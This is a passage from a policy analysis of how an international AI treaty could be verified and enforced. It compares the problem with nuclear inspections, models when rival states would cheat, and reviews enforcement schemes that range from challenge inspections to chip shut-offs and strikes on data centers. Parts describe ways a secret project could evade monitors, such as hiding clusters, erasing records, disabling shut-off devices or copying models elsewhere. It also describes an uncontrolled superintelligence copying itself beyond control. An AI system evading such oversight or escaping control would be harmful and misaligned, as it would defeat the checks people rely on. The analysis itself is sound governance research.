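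Compute inspectors would have less time than nuclear inspectors. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's main limit in less than two weeks, so an inspector who visited monthly could miss the whole run. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors recommend continuous monitoring of things such as electricity, chip exports and cloud services, along with visits to the largest facilities and any that show anomalies. They found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

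Physics determines how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA's significant quantities are the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries. But the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. If that amount halved every year, a limit set at a tenth of the dangerous level would lose its safety margin in less than three and a half years. Nuclear inspectors also have to adapt, since modern centrifuges enrich uranium faster than older ones, but they don't face a steady fall in the amount of material they are looking for.

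### What carries over to AI

Baker is cautiously optimistic about applying nuclear verification to AI. He thinks governments could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to ones that nuclear inspectors have already managed, if they prepare. They would first need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. He also thinks they should start a limited verification system early, with powers and methods they could expand once the political will existed.

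He bases the second recommendation on the history of nuclear verification, in which all of the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards first covered research reactors and some nuclear exports, and later expanded to every nuclear facility in a state. An early AI agreement could similarly let governments learn what inspections cost and which secrets they put at risk before much depended on the inspections.

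The nuclear record partly answers the objection that data centers are too sensitive to inspect. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. It is hard to argue that a data center's location is more sensitive than that. Inspecting its contents, however, poses a risk that inspecting missiles doesn't, because an inspector could copy a model and take it away. Baker's optimism also applies only to AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips, and he expects states to accept only less burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons unless they come to see the danger as more pressing.

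Others think the comparison is misleading. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Nobody has a comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

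This objection is strongest against agreements that depend on judging a model, such as Plan A's ceiling on capability or a permit for a supervised superintelligence. It is much weaker against a limit on chips or FLOP, which are physical quantities, even if FLOP are hard to measure.

Some of the verification methods have no nuclear track record. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, found precedents for satellite surveillance, customs checks and rewards for whistleblowers, but noted that nobody has established how well some proposed controls built into chips would work in practice. Inspecting AI also requires different skills. Andersson Sundén and co-authors estimate that IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectors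 would have to understand techniques that change every 6 to 24 months, and the companies they inspected would often want to hire them.

### How much failure each regime could survive

The NPT is still in force even though India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons in addition to the five nuclear states it recognizes. A new nuclear state is dangerous, but its government controls the weapons, other countries can try to deter it from using them, and a bomb can't build more bombs. An uncontrolled superintelligence might be impossible to deter and could copy itself onto any suitable chips it could reach. If the regime failed to prevent one, there might be nobody able to repair it.

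The IAEA aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of the most sensitive material from a declared facility. That is probably enough to discourage most governments from trying. But suppose that, over the life of an AI treaty, ten groups each tried to build an uncontrolled system. If verifiers had a 90 percent chance of catching each one in time, the chance of catching all ten would be only 35 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, verifiers would need about a 99 percent chance of catching each one.

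This calculation may be too pessimistic, because an AI treaty can forbid activities long before they become catastrophic, as the MIRI draft does. A secret project would probably have to break the rules many times before it succeeded. If it needed five violations, and each had an independent 50 percent chance of discovery, verifiers would have a 97 percent chance of discovering at least one. The chances might not be independent, though, since a project that hid one training run could use the same methods to hide the next.

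A wide margin would also let inspectors learn from their mistakes. Governments strengthened nuclear safeguards after they discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb. For an AI treaty to improve in the same way, the first serious violation that inspectors missed would have to fall well below the dangerous level, and the parties would have to take it seriously even though nobody had been hurt.

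## Why rivals would sign, and whether they could answer cheating in time

If one government stops developing AI while its rivals continue, it gives them time to overtake it. If its main rival stops too, both avoid some of the danger of a race and neither loses ground. But once the other side has stopped, each can gain still more by carrying on in secret. A treaty therefore has to make both governments want to join, and then ensure that neither finds it worthwhile to cheat.

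### The incentives to join and to cheat

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies these incentives for a leading country and a follower, each of which can pause or keep advancing. He assigns survival a value of 1 and full strategic control another 4.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Each gets 2.5 | Leader gets 0.6, follower 3.2 |
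| Leader advances | Leader gets 3.2, follower 0.6 | Each gets 1.0 |

If both countries pause, he assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Each then has a 90 percent chance of surviving with half of the control, which is worth 3. Subtracting 0.2 in costs leaves an expected payoff of 2.5. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent and the costs are 0.8, so the expected payoff is 1.0.

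Each country scores higher by advancing than by pausing, whether the other pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Without monitoring, both will therefore race and score 1.0, although each would score 2.5 if both paused. A treaty that keeps both paused would raise each country's score by 1.5, and neither would accept inspections that lowered its score by more than that.

In Gan's simulation of AI development, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The figure falls to 29 percent if only the leader pauses for a year to work on safety, and to 27 percent if both countries pause for a year. Pausing together helps because the pause can last longer. A leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months or the follower will overtake it, while a joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to reach the most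 advanced AI in the model also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it doesn't, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Two governments may refuse an agreement that would benefit them both. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who sees enough of a missile factory to be sure it makes nothing forbidden also learns where it is, how much it can produce and which parts would be hardest to replace, all of which would help a rival attack it. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies one side without endangering the other, and there may be no such level. The Soviet Union refused inspections in 1972 for fear of espionage, which fits this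 account.

The MIRI draft treaty's register of chip clusters would also serve as a list of targets, since the draft allows attacks on a violator's facilities as a last resort. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons, but both also had missile submarines at sea, which were hard to find and could retaliate. A large data center, by contrast, can't move, and it depends on substations and cooling plants that are easy to damage.

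The methods for protecting secrets answer only part of this objection. At best, hashes and guarded rooms would let a company prove what its chips computed without revealing its model, code or customers' data. They wouldn't hide the chips' location or number. Military and intelligence agencies might not want to reveal even how much computing they do.

The protective methods are also unfinished, so the earliest version of the regime would rely more on human inspectors and reveal more secrets than later versions. Plan A's open research would leave fewer secrets to protect, but the leader would lose much of its advantage.

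### How a follower catches up with a paused leader

Even if both governments accept the inspections, the leader needs enough time to respond if the follower cheats. Gan's model estimates how much time the leader would have.

He measures the leader's capability, F, on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With the values he chooses, capability grows at the rate

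dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the country's compute and x is the share it uses to make AI more capable. φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1 because better AI helps with the work. Because of the square root, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, so at a given level of capability the speed of research doubles each year.

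The follower's capability, F_B, grows in two ways:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. In the example, δ is 10.6 percent. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. But if the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and has to close the last of the gap mostly through its own slower research.

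The leader therefore has more time than its lead suggests. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed a and the initial gap were G, the follower would catch up in ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. When diffusion starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, a follower six months behind takes about 12 months to catch up. Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, also gives 12 months because he fitted it to the AI Futures Project's figure.

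If a follower cheats, the time the leader has to respond is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. The leader stays ahead if inspectors find the cheating and the leader begins to restart within that time.

The window shrinks even if both countries obey the treaty. Capability doesn't advance during the pause, but the countries keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts later can work faster. In the example, catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret program would be in time if it started at the beginning of the pause, but not if it started a year later.

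### Deterring a cheater at a price both will pay

Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret program, and w the response window in months. The chance that the program stays hidden throughout the window is e^(−mw). If it does, the cheater gets 3.2. If inspectors discover it in time, the other country resumes development and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating is no better than the 2.5 from cooperation when

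3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Inspectors then have at least a 32 percent chance of catching the cheater in time.

Monitoring must also be worth its cost to both countries. Gan sets that cost at 27m for each, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 discoveries a month. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

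| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Each country gets 1.0 without a treaty, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for the inspections. The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last point at which Gan finds that both would still cooperate. The date changes considerably with the assumptions:

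| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, is six months behind and learns nothing from it | Never begins |

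Matched safety research makes cooperation less dangerous, and therefore more valuable, without changing the rewards of cheating. In the example of a 36-month pause, with monitoring at half the cost, cooperation doesn't actually fail at month 31.8, because a secret program no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

The model's monitoring cost covers only resources. Under Coe and Vaynman's objection, it would also include the security each country loses by being open. In this example, a treaty can't begin if the total cost exceeds 47m, which would happen if governments valued the lost security at about three-quarters of what they spent on inspections.

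Deterring a government also takes much weaker monitoring than protecting everyone else does. At the minimum level, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives about a 49 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. For a 90 percent chance, which is the IAEA's goal for the most sensitive nuclear material, each would have to spend about 5.2 to protect a gain of 1.5. A government that weighed its interests as Gan assumes wouldn't cheat, but a reckless one, or one that overestimated its chances, probably could.

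### What the dates depend on

The 18.9-month figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he chose the costs and risks in the game himself. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A shorter catch-up time would be enough to prevent a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate around six months for the nearest Chinese company, which is already below the critical window.

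The result is especially sensitive to how dangerous a race is. When Gan replaces the game's risks with those from his simulation, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let a cheater win than resume the race, so its threat to resume deters nobody. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, but cooperation lasts only until month 10.4. If full-speed development by one country carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the threat is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they would stop paying for inspections almost immediately.

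He also treats any temporary lead as decisive. In the simulation, though, a follower that cheated from the start of a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the top of the scale first. In this model, a secret lead matters only if the cheater can use it straight away, for example to attack.

In the model, every finding is also true and public, so there are no false alarms. Real data center inspectors would have to distinguish violations from hardware failures and rounding errors, and then persuade other governments, while the time left to respond ran down.

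### What this means for Plan A

Plan A's pause would last from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as cooperation holds in the basic example. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation in a five-year pause would last until about month 37 under Gan's equations. Monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of what he assumes for cooperation to last until the pause was nearly over. By then the leader would have only about five weeks to discover a secret program and restart.

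These numbers are based on compute growing a thousandfold over the five years, or about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's recent figures for chip sales imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the basic example would hold for a little over two years, which is better but well short of five.

It matters more whether a cheater could use the new chips. Gan assumes that the secret program grows along with the country's compute. If verifiers tracked every new chip into a monitored data center, a secret program would have only the chips it had hidden before the treaty, and those would wear out. A government could seize its declared data centers, but the inspectors would notice, and the other side could respond at once. Good chip tracking would therefore do much to keep the window for responding from shrinking, at least until better algorithms reduced the number of chips a secret program needed.

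The hidden stock would have to be small. In the example, the follower's own research moves only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, and most of its progress comes from diffusion. Plan A would increase diffusion by publishing research, which would also narrow the gap between the two countries. According to Gan, countries that are more alike have less time to respond. Cooperation would last 12.4 months if the two were equal in compute and capability and a secret program needed 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage. If the program needed only six months' worth, cooperation would never begin.

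### "Pacing the Frontier"

AI companies face a similar problem, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers and influence to less cautious ones. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

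The statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Its particular concern was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control. It didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later.

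That is a much weaker position than support for a treaty, and Amodei's rejection of a pause in November is compatible with it. But if governments funded verification tools now, inspections would be cheaper when needed, and few changes in Gan's model extend cooperation more than cheaper inspections do.

### The US–China dialogue

When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI in general "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The next exchange was due by November.

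Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. People involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account associated with China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that they would take up specific questions in November. According to its post, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents a country must report and how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

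Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more modest aims on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same source reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

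Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Bessent said afterward that they had agreed AI shouldn't launch major military operations without human involvement, the main AI result reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry announced a future action plan for the whole relationship but gave no details or timetable. Neither article mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

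A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it doesn't limit which AI systems anyone may train. The incident channel is more relevant to a treaty, since a government that discovered an uncontrolled system would need to warn others quickly. But the channel would work only if that government chose to report the problem, and a government that was cheating would have a strong reason to stay silent.

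### Whether a deal would only help China

Many people in American politics think a slowdown would throw away the country's lead. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins". When Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown that month, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both value AI in global competition. Bessent considers the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

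China's record on trade gives these critics some support. Apart from soybeans, it has made only a fraction of the farm purchases it promised, and its exports of rare-earth minerals remain far below earlier levels. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China had learned to fulfill its promises step by step. If China treated an AI agreement the same way, the United States might stop its largest training runs at once while China spent months arguing about access for inspectors.

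The usual reply is that this is a reason to insist on verification. Some experts Nolan quotes propose mutual limits like those in nuclear arms control. China would then stop too, so the gap between the two countries would stay the same unless China cheated. The United States could also refuse to pause until inspectors had checked both countries' declared data centers. And if Lifland is right about how long safety research will take, the American lead alone doesn't leave enough time to finish it.

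This reply is convincing about a country that obeys the rules, but less so about one that waits for the right moment to break them. A constant gap in capability would look reassuring even as the time to respond got shorter. The United States could lengthen that time by keeping its methods secret. In Gan's model, halving diffusion increases the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity increases it to 13.3. Better security at American companies would therefore make a treaty safer, while Plan A's open research would shorten the catch-up time.

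For now, the US government is concentrating on chips, and new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the day Trump and Xi met. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gives up little by taking this position, since a shared slowdown would suit a country that was behind.

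But China would also have to want the treaty to last. A pause that preserved the American lead would leave China in second place, with less to lose from cheating. Gan normally assumes that a race would give each country half of the control. If the leader would get 55 percent instead, cooperation ends at month 10.8, and if it would get 60 percent, cooperation ends at month 2.9. If American negotiators pressed for terms that locked in a large advantage, China might soon have good reason to break the treaty.

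## Enforcement against violators and countries outside the treaty

In Gan's model, the only response to cheating is to start racing again, which brings back the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. The parties would therefore want other ways to stop a violator. The MIRI draft sets out a procedure that starts with a formal complaint and can end in an airstrike.

### From complaint to airstrike

If American intelligence agencies found signs of an undeclared data center in China, the United States would, under the draft, notify China, the Executive Council and the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical staff. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Scher and colleagues borrowed this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and shortened it because AI develops quickly.

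If the United States weren't satisfied with the explanation, it could ask the council for a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. If the council agreed, China would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

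If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions under Article XII of the draft. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, parties should first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attack must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must announce what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

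Challenge inspections are better suited to finding hidden chips than to determining what they computed. If China used all the time available to it, inspectors would enter the site six days after the complaint at the earliest, not counting the council's deliberations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a training run at the draft's limit in 28 hours, and its operator could erase the records before the inspectors arrived. But the operator would have trouble removing 10,000 chips from a building under observation, and an undeclared cluster of that size is a violation regardless of what it computed.

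### The power to block an inspection

The procedure is weakest when the suspect is the United States or China. They are the council's only initial members, and both must agree before it can order an inspection, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. The inspected country must also approve the individual inspectors. A formal finding that either the United States or China had broken the treaty would also need that country's consent.

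Article XII lets any party with credible evidence take Protective Actions, which the council reviews only afterward. In a dispute between the United States and China, one country could therefore bomb a building without the agreement it would need to inspect it. Scher and colleagues hope that the council will work fast enough for countries to wait for its rulings. Their draft also gives both countries all the information the technical staff collects, so that each can reach its own conclusions. If one refused an inspection, the other would have reason to be suspicious and could impose sanctions by itself. But the refusal wouldn't prove a violation, since the site might contain unrelated military secrets.

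The draft models its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are much harder to block. Under the convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes against it within 12 hours. On a council of two, that rule would require both members to object, so a suspected member couldn't block an inspection alone.

Even with this rule, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, from 1997 to 2022. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that countries tend not to request one when a great power protects the violator. Syria, for example, had Russia's protection. In 2020 the convention's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017, but they had investigated through special missions rather than a challenge inspection. An AI treaty might have less trouble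 finding accusers, because the United States and China would have strong reasons to accuse each other, though they might be slower to accuse their own allies.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that a sufficiently unusual pattern in electricity use or other monitoring data should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. The parties would agree on the triggers before they knew whose buildings would set them off.

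Choosing the triggers would be difficult. Cold-storage warehouses use electricity almost as steadily as data centers do, so a sensitive trigger would produce many false alarms, while a less sensitive one would miss small sites. A cheating government could also falsify its power grid records or refuse to admit inspectors. Refusal would clearly breach the treaty, whereas under the MIRI draft a council member may lawfully vote no.

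### Disabling each other's chips

Plan A relies less on such inspections than on each side's ability to disable the other's new chips, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep running. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that cruder shut-off devices could be used until this technology is ready.

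The data centers' locations are meant to make their destruction likely and bloodless if the deal breaks down. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, the United States couldn't defend a data center in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck the equipment before leaving. China could do the same in Canada. If the data centers were farther from the rival, the two countries might fight over them or leave them intact. Each country would also keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal, so that a breakdown would return both to roughly where they started.

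Plan A needs enforcement because it lets the world keep building chips while it holds back better algorithms. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

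At that speed, detecting a violation even a few days late could be fatal. Forethought adds that a cheater could copy its models and methods to another location before losing its data centers, and might secretly disable the shut-off devices beforehand. Chips hidden from the start wouldn't be affected. One member of the Plan A team estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute.

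Forethought's main worry is that the other side wouldn't go through with the destruction. Just as the United States doesn't launch a nuclear attack on Russia because Russia would retaliate, China would be discouraged from destroying American data centers because it would lose its own. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In Plan A's figures for 2040, China has 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States has 35 percent. After mutual destruction, they would fall back on compute in cold storage, of which China holds 8 percent and the United States 80 percent. To prevent quick rebuilding, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

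This objection is convincing if China mainly cares about its position relative to the United States. It is weaker if China's leaders believe that the American project is about to produce an uncontrolled superintelligence, because then letting it continue would be worse than losing every data center. But they would have to believe this firmly enough to act within days, and future leaders might not share the belief. Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would bomb data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone could intervene. Forethought also suggests that countries stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly instead. That would leave less to destroy, but better algorithms are more likely to leak to secret projects.

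*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay responding to the AI Futures Project, objects that Plan A gives governments almost no procedure short of destruction for settling disputes. In the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping settle a disagreement about a new training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling. The essay also points out that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, while governments would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. A government might also use the shut-off for other reasons, for example if it thought its rival's economy depended more on AI.

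One of Plan A's authors replied that the team would welcome a better procedure, but that openness and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present race. This is a fair defense of the plan's overall direction, but it gives a government little reassurance about its first serious dispute. The MIRI draft could supply some of the missing procedures, such as deadlines for explanations and rules for inspections. Plan A's shut-off devices could in turn give the MIRI draft a step between sanctions and bombing. With them, a government could respond to a suspicion by withholding permission from a single data center for a week, without destroying anything.

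The host countries might not cooperate either. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as sovereign countries with their own interests. He also expects exposed data centers to tempt governments to strike, seize or use them first during a false alarm. The cold-storage chips reduce this temptation somewhat, because neither side would lose everything, but they wouldn't replace most of what each side had built since the deal.

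### Deterrence without a treaty

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty, through what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to strikes on data centers. The threat of sabotage would deter any country from trying.

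In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) against its critics. They say that a government couldn't trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence, so powerful countries would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had designed a system for it. MAIM is meant to make this less chaotic. Governments would tell each other which activities they considered intolerable, above all AI research that runs without human involvement, and would start with limited attacks as a warning. They could add inspections and formal agreements later.

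Jason Ross Arnold points out that rivals can't easily see each other's progress and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead a country to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates such risks. That is true, but a treaty with inspectors in data centers would reduce these dangers much more than warnings between rivals would.

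Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a country would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow it down, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. This reply supports delay better than deterrence, because a country that expected to withstand the sabotage would still have a reason to race.

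Estimates also differ on how quickly AIs could reach superintelligence by improving themselves. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, warns that it could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If that is right for today's stock of chips, a rival might be able to sabotage the project in time, but that would become less likely as countries added chips.

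MAIM and a treaty overlap. Article XII relies on much the same threat, but the parties agree in advance what counts as a violation, and a suspected violator first faces a complaint and has a chance to explain. The more stable versions of MAIM also include verification.

### What attacks on nuclear programs have achieved

Governments have repeatedly attacked weapons programs in other countries. Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iraq in 1998 and on Iran as precedents for Article XII.

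| Attack | Immediate effect | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli airstrike on Iraq, 1981 | Destroyed the Osirak reactor | Iraq pursued a bomb in secret facilities |
| US and British bombing of Iraq, 1998 | Damaged suspected weapons sites | Inspectors stayed out for almost four years |
| Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, around 2010 | Wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges | Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium |
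| Israeli and US airstrikes on Iran, 2025 | Badly damaged enrichment plants | Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites |

All four did damage, but none fully resolved the problem. Historians still argue about whether the 1981 strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq more determined to build one. The 1998 bombing led to an especially serious loss of information. With no inspectors in the country, foreign governments came to believe that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programs, and they found out only after the 2003 invasion that it hadn't. Something similar may be happening in Iran, where the IAEA can no longer account for uranium it was checking before the war. The clearest success is probably Israel's 2007 strike on the suspected Syrian reactor at Dair Alzour, which Syria isn't known to have tried to replace.

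In some ways an AI project would be an easier target than a nuclear program. Iran could build new centrifuges itself, but few countries could replace thousands of AI chips if the treaty's members refused to sell to them, so destroying a large data center could set a small country back by years. Hendrycks and Khoja note that large data centers are also hard to put underground because they give off so much heat.

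Bombing a rogue data center can't destroy knowledge, and it can't reliably destroy a trained model, because the owner may have copied it elsewhere. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains that such a strike assumes AI development passes through a stage that others can detect and interrupt before anyone builds superintelligence. A strike before training finishes could prevent a dangerous model from existing, but one a week after it finishes might only scatter the people and files. Even a well-timed strike could lead the violator to expel inspectors and divide its remaining chips among small sites that are harder to find.

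### Weak countries, middle powers and nuclear powers

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join a treaty led by the United States and China. A country that stayed out normally couldn't buy AI chips or the machines for making them. It could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, though members could revoke that access. The draft encourages members to watch for dangerous projects in non-member countries but doesn't require it. Non-members would be subject to Protective Actions they never agreed to, which raises questions about sovereignty.

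Enforcement would probably work against a weak country with no chip industry. If it assembled a secret cluster from smuggled chips, the coalition could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, destroy the cluster with little fear of retaliation. Weak violators have often escaped punishment because a great power protected them, but the two most likely protectors would lead this coalition. The greater danger is that these two powers would attack on bad evidence, as happened in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

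Middle powers have more leverage. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all control parts of the chip supply chain, and Friedman expects them to bargain for technology, exemptions and security guarantees. For most middle powers, offering these benefits and threatening to cut trade would be much more practical than force, since many are American allies and the coalition could hardly bomb factories it depended on. Scher and colleagues suggest treating Taiwan as nuclear inspectors do. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

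Nuclear weapons make a country harder to coerce, even one with little AI industry. The UN has imposed sanctions on North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006 without getting it to disarm, and no country has bombed the nuclear program of a state that already had the bomb. If North Korea or Russia stayed outside the treaty, the coalition's best protection would be to keep large numbers of chips from reaching it. Cyberattacks might delay a project there but would carry some risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia might itself choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI projects.

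Force is hardest to use against the United States and China, the two countries most capable of building superintelligence. Article XII applies to them as it does to everyone else, but the promise not to retaliate would depend on a government that had nuclear missiles and had already broken the treaty. A limited strike on a remote data center might not start a nuclear war, but neither side could be sure of that.

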